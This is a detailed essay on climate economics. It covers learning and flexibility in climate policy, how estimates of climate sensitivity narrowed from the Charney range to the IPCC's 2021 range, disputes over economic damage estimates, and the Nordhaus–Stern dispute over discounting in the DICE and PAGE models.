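Economic theorists have also disagreed about how far Arrow and Fisher's result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice in most cases, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. This argument is less useful in climate policy, where people disagree about which choice is most flexible.

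### Taking a first step and correcting it

A government can choose a policy between a full programme and nothing. Schlesinger had argued in 1991 that a ten-year delay would add little warming. A year later, in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992) treated the first ten years as a step that later governments would revise. They modelled a world that began in 1992 with either moderate emissions cuts, made only by saving energy, or aggressive cuts, made by switching fuels as well. From 2002 it followed the cheapest policy that would keep warming within a chosen limit.

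| Climate sensitivity | Warming limit above which the moderate start was cheaper |
|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

For a limit of 2°C, the aggressive start was cheaper if climate sensitivity was 2.5°C or 4.5°C, and the moderate start was cheaper if it was 1.5°C or less. The right first step therefore depended on climate sensitivity, which nobody knew in 1992. Even the moderate start involved saving energy at once. Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, gave fixed emission targets lower near-term priority than research on cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries, all of which cost money before the uncertainty is resolved.

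A more recent model, presented in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026), also supports early research. In the model, a planner decides how much to emit and how much to spend on research into a fully clean technology. At first the planner does not know how steeply damage will rise at high temperatures. At some point between 1.5°C and 2.5°C of warming, an event reveals which of twenty damage curves is the true one. The event becomes more likely as the planet warms within that range.

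The planner may also distrust the probabilities in the model and look for policies that would still work reasonably well if those probabilities were too optimistic. Barnett and colleagues solve the model for a planner who accepts the probabilities and for two more cautious planners. The planner who accepts them initially spends 0.63 percent of output on research, while the most cautious spends 3.34 percent, more than five times as much. The most cautious planner's initial emissions are only 9 percent lower.

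When the news about damage arrives, the typical planner reduces emissions by a further 10 to 12 percent. Research spending may go up or down. The most cautious planner usually spends between 4.9 and 6.8 percent of output on research just before the news, and between 0.4 and 9.5 percent just after. The best policy in this model therefore combines substantial early spending on research with emission cuts that deepen once the planner knows more.

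In a simplified version of the model, research spending rises with the planner's caution at first, then falls when caution becomes extreme. A successful discovery ends emissions in the model and removes much of what the planner fears, which makes research more attractive to a cautious planner. But a cautious planner also expects the discovery to take longer, which makes research less attractive.

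Barnett and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative, and the large role for research depends partly on their assumption that a single discovery can end all emissions. Their comparison of the planner's choices before and after the news also differs from Webster's test, because it shows how the planner responds to learning but not how much the planner would have done at the start with no prospect of learning. Barnett and colleagues also leave out gradual learning about how strongly emissions warm the planet, partly because such learning has been slow.

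## Did uncertainty about climate sensitivity shrink with time?

In 1991 Schlesinger thought a ten-year delay would leave enough time to find out how sensitive the climate was. But in 2001 the IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity as it had in 1990, 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Scientists did not narrow it much until 2020, when the planet had already warmed by more than 1°C.

### Four decades of estimates

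The range dates from 1979, when a panel led by the MIT meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C (Sousounis, 2020). According to *Boundary Objects*, the ranges in early assessments summarised the results of different climate models. They showed how far the models disagreed but didn't give the probability that the true value lay within the range. Even so, the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, made the range one of his key messages to governments in Berlin in 1995.

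Later assessments attached probabilities to their ranges. The IPCC uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. The table also includes a 2020 assessment by a large group of scientists led by Steven Sherwood.

| Assessment | Main range | Probability attached to it | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | none | none |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | none | none |
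| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | none | none |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | at least 66% | none |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | at least 66% | at least 90% chance of more than 1.5°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | at least 66% | at most 5% chance below 1°C, at most 10% above 6°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | 66% | 90% chance of 2.3–4.7°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | at least 66% | at least 90% chance of 2–5°C |

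Uncertainty about climate sensitivity did not shrink steadily. In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower end of its range to 2°C and gave 3°C as the most likely value. In 2013 it brought the lower end back down and gave no best estimate because different lines of evidence disagreed, as the blog Making Science Public (2013) reported. Pindyck concludes that uncertainty grew between those two assessments. A government that decided in 2007 to wait for a clearer answer would have faced more uncertainty in 2013.

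The 2021 range is half as wide as Charney's. Its lower end is one degree higher and its upper end only half a degree lower, so most of the narrowing came from evidence against low sensitivity. Mild warming, the outcome in which waiting would have saved the most money, became much less likely.

### Why the upper end was hard to exclude

Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, two scientists at the University of Washington, offered an explanation for the slow progress. If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Let *f* be the share of any warming that returns as further warming through such feedbacks. If *f* is 0.65, the first 1.2 degrees cause another 0.78, which cause another 0.51, and so on. The total is

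warming = 1.2 / (1 − *f*)

or 3.4°C in this case. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, took 0.65 as a typical estimate of *f*, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If *f* is one standard deviation lower, at 0.52, the planet warms by 2.5°C. If it is one standard deviation higher, at 0.78, the planet warms by 5.5°C. The same error in *f* therefore takes off about 0.9 degrees in one direction and adds about 2 degrees in the other.

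Clouds cause most of the uncertainty. In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker used, water vapour and the related change in how air cools with height had the largest combined feedback, at 0.31, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The cloud feedback was smaller, at 0.22, but its standard deviation was 0.12.

Roe and Baker argued that foreseeable research on feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of sensitivity. If research halved the standard deviation of the feedback factor *f* from 0.20 to 0.10, while the average stayed at 0.65, their formula would still give an 18 percent chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C. Some probability would shift out of this interval towards the middle of the distribution, but about as much would shift into it from above 8°C, where the probability would fall from 16 percent to 2 percent. They correctly predicted that the next IPCC range would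 not differ greatly from the one in 2007.

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau argued in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (2009) that the pessimistic conclusion came from an unusual definition of uncertainty. They measured the overall spread instead and found that it shrinks almost in proportion to the uncertainty about feedbacks. This agrees with the formula, in which halving the standard deviation of the feedback estimate from 0.13 to 0.065 narrows the one-standard-deviation range for sensitivity from 2.5–5.5°C to 2.9–4.2°C, less than half as wide. Roe and Baker had shown that moderately high sensitivity is hard to rule out, not that sensitivity is unpredictable.

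Zaliapin and Ghil (2010) disputed the assumption that *f* stays the same as the planet warms, and argued that the extreme uncertainty appears only in an essentially linear system. Roe and Baker had made a preliminary check of two such effects and found them equivalent to lowering *f* by 0.01 or 0.02. Changes about 25 times as strong would be needed to remove the lopsided shape completely. Their bell curve for *f* also gives some probability to values of 1 or more, which would mean physically impossible runaway warming. Roe and Baker acknowledged this and reported that removing the extreme tail makes little difference to the interval just above the IPCC range.

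A bigger limit on their argument is that it applied only to research into feedbacks. Scientists can also estimate sensitivity from how much the planet warmed or cooled in the past, without first working out every feedback.

### What narrowed the range

Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of feedbacks, temperature records since the nineteenth century, and reconstructions of much older climates. Each leaves a wide range on its own. Studies listed in *An observation-based scaling model for climate sensitivity estimates* inferred ranges as different as 0.9–3.2°C and 2.1–7.1°C from modern measurements. Combining the evidence narrows the range because the true value has to fit all of it. If each of three independent lines of evidence makes 5°C half as plausible as 3°C, together they make it one-eighth as plausible.

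Better climate models did not produce the narrower range. Their estimates had not converged, and the range from the newest models extended higher, according to *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity*. *Increased risk of near term global warming* notes that a third of the newer models put sensitivity above 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with the historical record.

The combined estimate depends on how scientists weigh the evidence. Sherwood's group tested less favourable assumptions and got a likely range of 2.3–4.5°C, close to the IPCC's in 2007. Nic Lewis, an independent researcher who has long argued for low sensitivity, reworked their analysis with different data and statistical methods and got a likely range of 1.75–2.7°C. Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity* questions his reworking. *Is Seeking Certainty in Climate Sensitivity Measures Counterproductive* raises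 a different objection, that the method copes badly with surprises and that a narrower range may itself be bad for policy.

Observed warming narrowed the range of estimates mostly by making low values less plausible. By 2025 carbon dioxide was 53 percent above its pre-industrial level, which has about 60 percent of the warming influence of a doubling. If climate sensitivity were 1.5°C, that much carbon dioxide would eventually cause about 0.9°C of warming, but the planet was already 1.43°C warmer in 2025. This is only a rough check, because other gases have added to the warming and pollution particles have offset some of it, but the observed warming is hard to reconcile with a very low sensitivity. The temperature record is weaker evidence against high values, because the particles and the slow response of the oceans may have hidden warming that is still to come. Scientists excluded high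 values largely by studying past climates, including how cold the last ice age was.

Most of the narrowing therefore seems to have come from research that didn't require the planet to keep warming. Schlesinger and Jiang had asked for a crash research programme during the ten-year delay they proposed. A larger effort in the 1990s might have narrowed the uncertainty sooner, though some of the work needed long satellite records, which more funding couldn't have sped up.

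### Learning slowly, and learning the wrong thing

Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian Learning, Growth, and Pollution*, estimated how long it would take to learn about sensitivity from temperature alone. In their model, a planner updates its belief about the climate each year, but random variation in temperature obscures the effect of greenhouse gases, so the planner needs more than ninety years to learn the true relationship with confidence. Higher emissions shorten the wait by strengthening the signal, but they also cause more damage. Scientists have learned faster because they had other evidence, but it still took them about three times as long as Schlesinger hoped.

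More research can also move people away from the truth. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) called this "negative learning" in a paper of that name. In one of their cases, scientists in the early 1980s repeatedly lowered their estimates of how much ozone industrial chemicals would eventually destroy. Then in 1985 British researchers reported severe losses over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Oppenheimer and colleagues also simulated negative learning about climate change and found that it could lead a well-meaning planner into costly mistakes. In the usual model of waiting, by contrast, the planner receives news that may be incomplete but doesn't mislead.

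The IPCC's 2013 range for climate sensitivity may be a mild example of a revision in the wrong direction. Surface warming had been slow since the late 1990s, and some studies of the temperature record pointed to low sensitivity. The IPCC lowered the bottom of its range to 1.5°C, then raised it to 2.5°C in the next assessment. Nobody knows the true value, so it is too early to be sure which revision was the mistake.

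Recent evidence has mostly weakened the case for low values. *10 New Insights in Climate Science 2026/2027* reports that the oceans keep absorbing more heat as the gap widens between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. Myhre and colleagues (2025) compared satellite measurements of that gap with climate models and found that models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C could not reproduce its growth. In 2025, former NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues estimated sensitivity at about 4.5°C, above the IPCC's likely range. Their estimate depends on how much warming has been masked by pollution particles, which remains disputed. The IPCC has not yet published its assessment of these results.

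### Estimates of economic damage spread out

A government also needs to know how much harm a given amount of warming will do. In 1991 Nordhaus estimated that 3°C of warming would cost 1 to 2 percent of world output, which he called an "informed hunch", according to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*. Harvard Magazine's *What is the Economic Impact of Climate Change on Global GDP?* (2024) reports that a large body of later work put the loss at 1 to 3 percent for each degree.

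Reviewers of the same literature disagreed about how much income would be lost at 3°C of warming. In 2017, Nordhaus and Moffat estimated about 2 percent, while Howard and Sterner estimated 7 to 8 percent before counting catastrophes. Howard and Sterner were still examining the disagreement nine years later in *Methodology Matters* (2026).

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig then estimated in a working paper that each 1°C of warming lowers world output by 12 percent, so 3°C would lower it by roughly a third. Earlier economists had mostly compared a country's output with its own temperature. Bilal and Känzig used changes in global temperature, such as those after volcanic eruptions, because extreme wind and rain often follow global conditions more closely than local ones. The Quarterly Journal of Economics made the study its lead article in May 2026. Bertram (2026), in *Damages function and discount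 rate*, told a tribunal that the study completely overturned the older figures. At the other extreme, the Department of Energy's *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) presents it as the mainstream view in economics that the effects of warming are too small to justify aggressive emissions cuts.

The best-known high estimate of climate damage did not hold up under scrutiny. In *The economic commitment of climate change* (Nature, April 2024), Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated that climate change would lower world income by 19 percent within 26 years and, with high emissions, by about 62 percent by 2100. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors based its damage scenarios on the paper.

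Critics traced much of the result to Uzbekistan. The country's figures for 1995 to 1999 used the wrong exchange rate, so its economy appeared to jump when a new data series began in 2000. Correcting the data reduced the projected loss by 2100 to 23 percent, close to earlier estimates, according to *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* in the Italian university magazine Il Bo Live. Christof Schötz, another critic, showed that the study treated neighbouring regions as more independent of one another than they were, which made the results look too certain.

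Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed their statistical model. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) gives the revised mid-century loss as 17 percent, with a likely range of 6 to 31 percent instead of 11 to 29. Nature judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025, intending to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions with linked economies. The retraction does not affect Bilal and Känzig's estimate, which uses different data and a different method. But it is alarming that one country's faulty figures could nearly triple an estimate for the whole world.

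Economists have found it harder than climate scientists to check one kind of evidence against another. They have no equivalent of an ice age to study, and no modern economy has experienced 3°C of warming. Pindyck calls the equations that convert warming into lost output "essentially just arbitrary functions", because no theory and little evidence supports them. People will also adapt in ways nobody can predict from the past. The weather records economists use are uncertain too. *Observational uncertainty is the primary source of climate uncertainty in impacts projections*, a 2026 preprint, reports that allowing for this can widen the climate-related spread of damage projections by up to 300 percent.

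Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed in 1997 that the world would learn in 2020 what concentration of carbon dioxide is safe. Sherwood's group published its estimate of climate sensitivity that year, but a government would also need to know how much climate change will cost the economy. Estimates of that cost vary so widely that, as Jennifer Morris of MIT puts it, "they're not really helpful for making decisions."

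### Whether governments acted on the answer

The narrower range would have been useful much earlier. In Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger's 1992 model, the choice between a moderate and an aggressive start depended on climate sensitivity, and governments were to reconsider that choice in 2002, after the first decade. The IPCC did not settle on a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C until 2021. That range favours the aggressive start for a 2°C limit.

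No obvious policy change followed the new range. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C, when the likely range was still as wide as Charney's. After the range narrowed, emissions continued to rise, and those from fossil fuels and cement reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*. Countries' latest pledges imply a 12 percent cut in global emissions between 2019 and 2035, while a path consistent with 1.5°C requires about 55 percent. One reason may be that the best estimate remained at 3°C, so governments that had planned around the middle of the range had no apparent reason to change their plans.

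## Nordhaus against Stern on the pace of emission cuts

Economists recommended carbon prices long before they agreed on the damage from warming. In 2006 and 2007, two of these recommendations conflicted. Nordhaus used his model to recommend a price of roughly $10 on a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015, rising slowly for the rest of the century. The Stern Review of October 2006 called for strong, immediate emission cuts. Nordhaus and Stern both accepted mainstream climate science and wanted a price on carbon. They differed mainly over how much a loss in the distant future should count today.

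### How DICE produces a policy ramp

DICE treats the world as one region and describes its economy with a handful of equations, as The New Rambler's *Gambling on the Climate* explains. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) presents a recent version that has new numbers but keeps the form of the earlier damage and abatement equations.

In the model, output depends on productivity, the number of workers and capital, such as machines and buildings. If capital grows by 10 percent and nothing else changes, output grows by about 3 percent. In each five-year period, the world divides its output between consumption, which people enjoy at once, and investment, which adds to capital and so raises later output. Production also causes emissions, though emissions per dollar of output fall as technology improves.

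Climate equations convert the emissions into warming, with a delay. The warming then destroys part of the world's output:

share of output lost = 0.003467 × *T*²

where *T* is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. The loss is 1.4 percent of output at 2°C, 3.1 percent at 3°C and 5.5 percent at 4°C. Going from 3°C to 4°C therefore does more than twice as much damage as going from 1°C to 2°C.

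Abatement also uses up output. With the technology of 2020, its cost is

share of output spent = 0.109 × *μ*^2.6

where *μ* is the share of emissions that the world cuts. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that a clean technology could replace all fossil fuels in 2050 at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and that this price falls by 1 percent a year until then, which implies about $700 in 2020. The carbon price that brings about a smaller cut is this figure multiplied by *μ*^1.6.

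| Share of emissions cut in 2020 | Cost, share of output | Carbon price needed, per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | about $17 |
| 20% | 0.17% | about $53 |
| 50% | 1.8% | about $230 |
| 100% | 10.9% | about $700 |

On the path with the highest discounted welfare, cutting the last tonne of emissions in each period costs as much as the damage that tonne would have done.

The carbon price rises because a tonne emitted later does more damage, valued at the time of emission. The economy is larger by then, so the same percentage loss is a larger sum, and the planet is warmer, so a little extra warming does more harm. The worst damage is also closer, so discounting reduces it less. Clean technology also gets cheaper, so a given carbon price cuts emissions more. In the model's early decades, most of the money saved by cutting emissions slowly goes into ordinary capital, which earns a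 high return.

Nordhaus called this path a policy ramp. He published two slightly different versions of it, one in a 2007 article reviewing the Stern Review and the other in his 2008 book *A Question of Balance*. Reason's *The Cost of Cooling the Climate* reported the prices from the book's model. Nordhaus gave his prices per tonne of carbon. Burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so dividing his prices by 3.67 gives the price per tonne of carbon dioxide.

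| Year | 2007 article, per tonne of carbon | Per tonne of CO2 | 2008 book, per tonne of carbon | Per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $35 | $10 | $42 | $11 |
| 2050 | $85 | $23 | $90 | $25 |
| 2100 | $206 | $56 | $207 | $56 |

The book's carbon price for 2015, $11 a tonne, would have added about 10 cents to the price of a US gallon of petrol. In the article's version, the world would have cut its emissions by 14 percent in 2015, 25 percent in 2050 and 43 percent in 2100. That is a slow start, but it would have required a worldwide carbon price, which no government was close to delivering. Some economists thought even this went too far. Murphy (2008), for example, attacked Nordhaus's case for a carbon tax in *Rolling the DICE*.

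### How Stern arrived at 5 to 20 percent

Stern's team used PAGE, an integrated assessment model built by Chris Hope of Cambridge. PAGE draws uncertain quantities such as climate sensitivity at random, so the team could run it many times and average the results. They projected losses up to 2200 and assumed the percentage loss stayed the same after that.

To express centuries of uneven losses as a single number, the Stern Review calculated the constant percentage cut in consumption, starting now and lasting forever, that would reduce welfare as much as climate change does. The size of that cut depended on what the review counted.

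| What the calculation includes | Equivalent permanent loss of consumption |
|---|---|
| Market damage and the risk of catastrophe | 5% |
| Also damage to health and the environment | 11% |
| Also stronger climate feedbacks | 14% |
| Also extra weight for losses in poor countries | about 20% |

The Stern Review estimated that holding greenhouse gases at 500 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent would cost about 1 percent of world output a year by 2050. One method added up the cost of replacing each polluting technology and gave a range from a 1 percent gain to a 3.5 percent loss. The other compared the results of existing economic models. In 2008 Stern doubled his central figure to 2 percent because climate change was moving faster than he had expected.

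Comparing losses of 5 to 20 percent with a cost of 1 percent somewhat overstates the case for action, since the planet would still warm at 550 parts per million and some of the damage would remain. The phrase "now and forever" also misled some readers. Nordhaus pointed out that in the calculation behind the 14 percent figure, average losses were only 0.4 percent of output in 2060 and 2.9 percent in 2100, and reached 13.8 percent in 2200. A permanent cut of 14 percent is equivalent to this path only because the Review gave the centuries after 2200 nearly full weight and added a penalty for risk.

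Tol and Yohe (2006) were surprised that a review of existing research had produced numbers so far outside the range of that research. They accepted that the low discount rate was open to debate, but accused Stern's team of counting risk twice and of assuming that people would stay equally vulnerable to the climate for two centuries or more. The second objection is strong, because a country that grows several times richer can afford sea walls, air conditioning and better hospitals.

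### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually derive the discount rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *r* is the discount rate on goods, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, *δ*, is the rate at which a person's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. The parameter *η* measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if *η* is 1 and a quarter as much if *η* is 2.

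The rule follows from these definitions. Consumption grows at rate *g*, so the benefit from an extra dollar falls at rate *η* × *g*. The planner discounts later welfare at rate *δ*. The value of a future dollar therefore falls at the sum of these rates.

| | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today of $1,000 of damage in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4 |

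The two present values differ by a factor of 60. Changing only Stern's *δ* to 1.5 percent would reduce his present value from $247 to $61, changing only his *η* to 2 would reduce it to $67, and changing only his growth rate to Nordhaus's would reduce it to $122. Nordhaus therefore got more of his high rate from expecting future people to be rich and money to matter less to them than from giving their welfare less weight through *δ*, which most accounts of the dispute concentrate on.

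The table exaggerates the gap over a century, because growth slows in DICE and the discount rate falls with it. In the 2023 version, the rate falls from 4.5 percent in 2020 to 3.4 percent in 2100. But even at that version's average of 3.9 percent, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth only $20 today.

Climate damage also grows with the economy, which makes Stern's choice of *η* = 1 especially powerful. Suppose that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does $1 of damage this year, and that the damage grows at rate *g* forever. Its total present value is

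1 / (*r* − *g*) = 1 / (*δ* + (*η* − 1) × *g*)

This comes to $29 with Nordhaus's numbers and $1,000 with Stern's, where growth cancels out of the formula and only the 0.1 percent remains. Half of the $1,000 comes from damage more than 690 years away. Nordhaus calculated that more than half of the losses in the Stern Review occur after the year 2800.

In his 2007 article, Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's values for *δ* and *η*. The best carbon price for 2015 rose from $35 to about $360 per tonne of carbon (from $10 to $98 per tonne of carbon dioxide), and the best cut in emissions that year rose from 14 to 53 percent. Stern had estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide would cause $85 of damage if emissions continued unchecked. Nordhaus's and Stern's models thus gave similar answers when they discounted the future similarly.

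Nordhaus then kept Stern's *δ* and raised *η* until the model's return on capital again matched what investors earn. The carbon price fell almost to its original level. Someone can therefore agree with Stern that all generations count equally and still arrive at Nordhaus's ramp.

### Ethics and market returns

Stern argued that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. Ramsey himself had called discounting later welfare ethically indefensible. Stern accepted only one reason for doing it, that future people might not exist, and his rate of 0.1 percent a year implies an almost 10 percent chance that humanity dies out within a century. Nordhaus's rate of 1.5 percent implies weights that few people would defend if asked about them directly: the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 22 percent as much as that of someone living today, and after two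 centuries for 5 percent.

Nordhaus chose *δ* and *η* together so that his model would reproduce the returns people actually earn and the amounts they save. He did not defend the values as ethics. Barrage and Nordhaus follow the same method. On this view, a society that wants to help its descendants should look for the investment that helps them most. Suppose that $100 of abatement prevents $2,000 of damage a century from now, a return of 3 percent a year. The project would pass at Stern's discount rate. But $100 in ordinary capital that earns 5.5 percent would grow to about $24,500, and future people would prefer to inherit that.

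This argument has the same weakness as the 1990s case for cutting later, since no institution sets the $100 aside and gives the proceeds to the people harmed by warming. People born in the next century also take no part in the markets that set today's returns.

It is also unclear which market return to use. Shares have earned much more than safe government bonds, largely because they lose value in bad times. A high rate suits abatement if its benefits are largest when the economy is doing well. But if they are largest when warming has made people poor, abatement resembles insurance, and a rate below the bond return could be right.

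Nordhaus had a sharper objection to Stern's rate. He imagined scientists discovering a flaw in the climate system that will permanently lower consumption by 0.1 percent from 2200. By the Review's method, people today should be willing to give up 56 percent of a year's consumption to repair it. With Nordhaus's *δ* and *η* and steady growth of 2 percent, they should give up less than 0.003 percent. The first answer sounds absurdly large, even though a permanent loss harms an unlimited number of people, and the second sounds too small. No single pair of values for *δ* and *η* in the Ramsey rule seems to fit most people's judgements about both the next thirty years and the next three hundred.

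### How much more a rich generation needs

Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, accepted Stern's low *δ* but objected to setting *η* at 1. This parameter sets how much a richer future counts relative to a poorer present, and it also measures how much a society dislikes inequality. With *η* at 1, taking $100 from a poor person is justified if it gives someone ten times richer more than $1,000, while with *η* at 2 the gain must exceed $10,000. Dasgupta thought values between 2 and 4 more reasonable. If future generations will be richer, a society that cares about equality should hesitate to make large sacrifices for them.

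He tested Stern's numbers by asking how much they would have a society save. In a simple economy where capital earns a return *R* and technology stands still, the best share of output to save is

(*R* − *δ*) / (*η* × *R*)

If capital earns 4 percent, Stern's values imply saving 97.5 percent of output. Raising *η* to 3 lowers the share to 32.5 percent, which is high but conceivable. The calculation omits technical progress, which makes future people richer whether or not anyone saves for them and so lowers the best saving rate considerably. Even so, almost nobody who uses *η* = 1 to argue for emission cuts also argues for saving so much elsewhere in the economy.

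A higher *η* does not always weaken the case for cuts, because it also gives more weight to losses among the poor, who suffer much of the harm from warming, and to bad outcomes in which people end up poorer than today. A model with a single average consumer and steady growth leaves out both effects. Dasgupta's objection is strongest if future victims are rich, but many of them may be farmers in countries that have grown little.

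### Uncertain rates and scarce nature

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubted Stern's low discount rate but added that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they usually admit. This uncertainty favours action, because the planner should average the present values produced by the possible rates rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1.4 or 5.5 percent. The present value of $1,000 of damage in a century is then either $247 or $4, and the average is about $125, the same as at a known rate of 2.1 percent. Discounting at the average rate of 3.45 percent would give only $32. Over longer periods the effective rate falls further towards 1.4 percent, because the high rate makes the damage almost worthless and the low rate supplies nearly the whole average.

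Weitzman concluded that Stern may have been right for the wrong reasons, because the small chance of a catastrophe was the better argument for strong action.

Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson, two Swedish researchers, showed in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008) that early cuts could be right even at Nordhaus's discount rate. Economic growth produces more cars and telephones but no more coral reefs or wild rivers. As people get richer, they will be willing to pay more for what is left of nature. The yearly rise in its price compared with ordinary goods is

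(growth of goods − growth of nature) / *σ*

where *σ* measures how easily people can replace nature with goods. If goods grow by 2 percent a year, nature doesn't grow and *σ* is 0.5, the price rises by 4 percent a year. Subtracting that from a discount rate of 5.5 percent leaves 1.5 percent, nearly Stern's rate. A loss of nature worth $1,000 at today's prices, a century from now, then counts as $223.

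DICE already lets damage grow in line with income, which is equivalent to assuming a *σ* of 1. This leaves an effective rate of 3.5 percent and a present value of $30. Sterner and Persson put nature into DICE with a *σ* of 0.5, kept Nordhaus's discounting and found that emissions should fall at least as fast as with Stern's low rate. Nobody knows the true value of *σ*. People can perhaps replace a lost beach with a swimming pool, but they can't replace a failed monsoon. The result still shows that Nordhaus's ramp depends on both a high discount rate and the assumption that more goods can make up for what warming destroys.

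### Experts choose a rate

Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018) asked more than 200 economists who had published on discounting which rate they would recommend for long-term public projects. The median answer was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. At 2 percent, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $135 today. Stern's 1.4 percent is much closer to the median than Nordhaus's 5.5 percent, but the comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, because the survey asked about a rate without risk and he used the return on risky capital.

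Martin Hänsel and colleagues (2020) then ran DICE with each expert's views on *δ* and *η*, after updating its carbon cycle, temperature equations and damage estimate. The best policy kept warming within 2°C under about three-quarters of the experts' views and within 1.5°C under about one-third. In Nordhaus's version at the time, the best policy led to 3.5°C of warming in 2100. Discounting explains only part of the difference, because the other updates also led to deeper cuts.

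Other economists reached similar limits by changing the damage estimates instead. Nicole Glanemann, Sven Willner and Anders Levermann used a higher damage estimate in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) and found that the best limit was around 2°C. Stern and Simon Dietz kept Nordhaus's discounting but let warming slow economic growth, made extreme warming more harmful and allowed for a high climate sensitivity. With these changes, Stern no longer needed a low discount rate to justify strong early cuts. He and Dietz recommended a carbon price between $32 and $103 per tonne of carbon dioxide for 2015, three to nine times the price in Nordhaus's 2008 book.

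Some researchers choose the temperature limit themselves instead of using the model to find the best one. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) does this, using a version of DICE that builds on Hänsel's to find the cheapest way to meet the chosen limit. In such a calculation, discounting still affects the timing of the cuts, but it no longer determines how much warming people should accept.

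### How far Nordhaus's own price rose

Around 2000, the recommended price in DICE was less than $10 per tonne of carbon in 2005, rising to only $140 in 2195, according to *The Economics of Inaction on Climate Change* (2006). The 2005 price equals less than $3 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The Carbon Tax Center's *Is the rift between Nordhaus and Stern evaporating with rising temperatures* (2014) calculates that by 2008 Nordhaus wanted a price of about $8 per short ton for 2005, in 2012 dollars. His later estimates kept rising.

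| Estimate | Year the price applies to | Price per tonne of CO2 | In dollars of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2015 | $11 | 2005 |
| 2011 | 2015 | $12 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2015 | $31 | 2010 |
| 2023 | 2020 | about $50 | 2019 |

Nordhaus's carbon price roughly tripled in the fifteen years after 2008. Converted to a 2020 price in 2019 dollars, the 2008 ramp gives roughly $17, the 2017 estimate about $42 and the 2023 version about $50. Little changed between 2008 and 2011, when Nordhaus still called the discount rate the main open question. Most of the increase came by 2017, when he also expected the price to grow by 3 percent a year until 2050.

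Nordhaus's public position moved less steadily than his carbon price. In *The Climate Casino* (2013), he called for an immediate, substantial carbon tax that would more than double by 2030, and put the best limit at 2.3°C of warming if every country took part in an efficient policy. Paul Krugman, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, reported that Nordhaus was surprised to find that discounting made little difference to the best policy. Hänsel's results do not support this, since differences over discounting alone put experts on different sides of both the 1.5°C and the 2°C limit. Nordhaus's estimate of the best limit rose well above 3°C a few years after the book, then fell below 3°C in the 2023 version of his model.

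In 2017, Nordhaus found that the world was unlikely to stay below 2°C. The physicist Mark Buchanan, writing in Bloomberg View, attributed this change of tone to a better treatment of uncertainty and of how carbon dioxide affects temperature. Buchanan complained that the advice had gone from doing a little and mostly waiting to regretting that it was too late. That is harsh on Nordhaus, who had always asked for a rising carbon price and had seen hardly any government adopt one. But the price he proposed started low partly because his early models understated the problem, judging by what he later believed.

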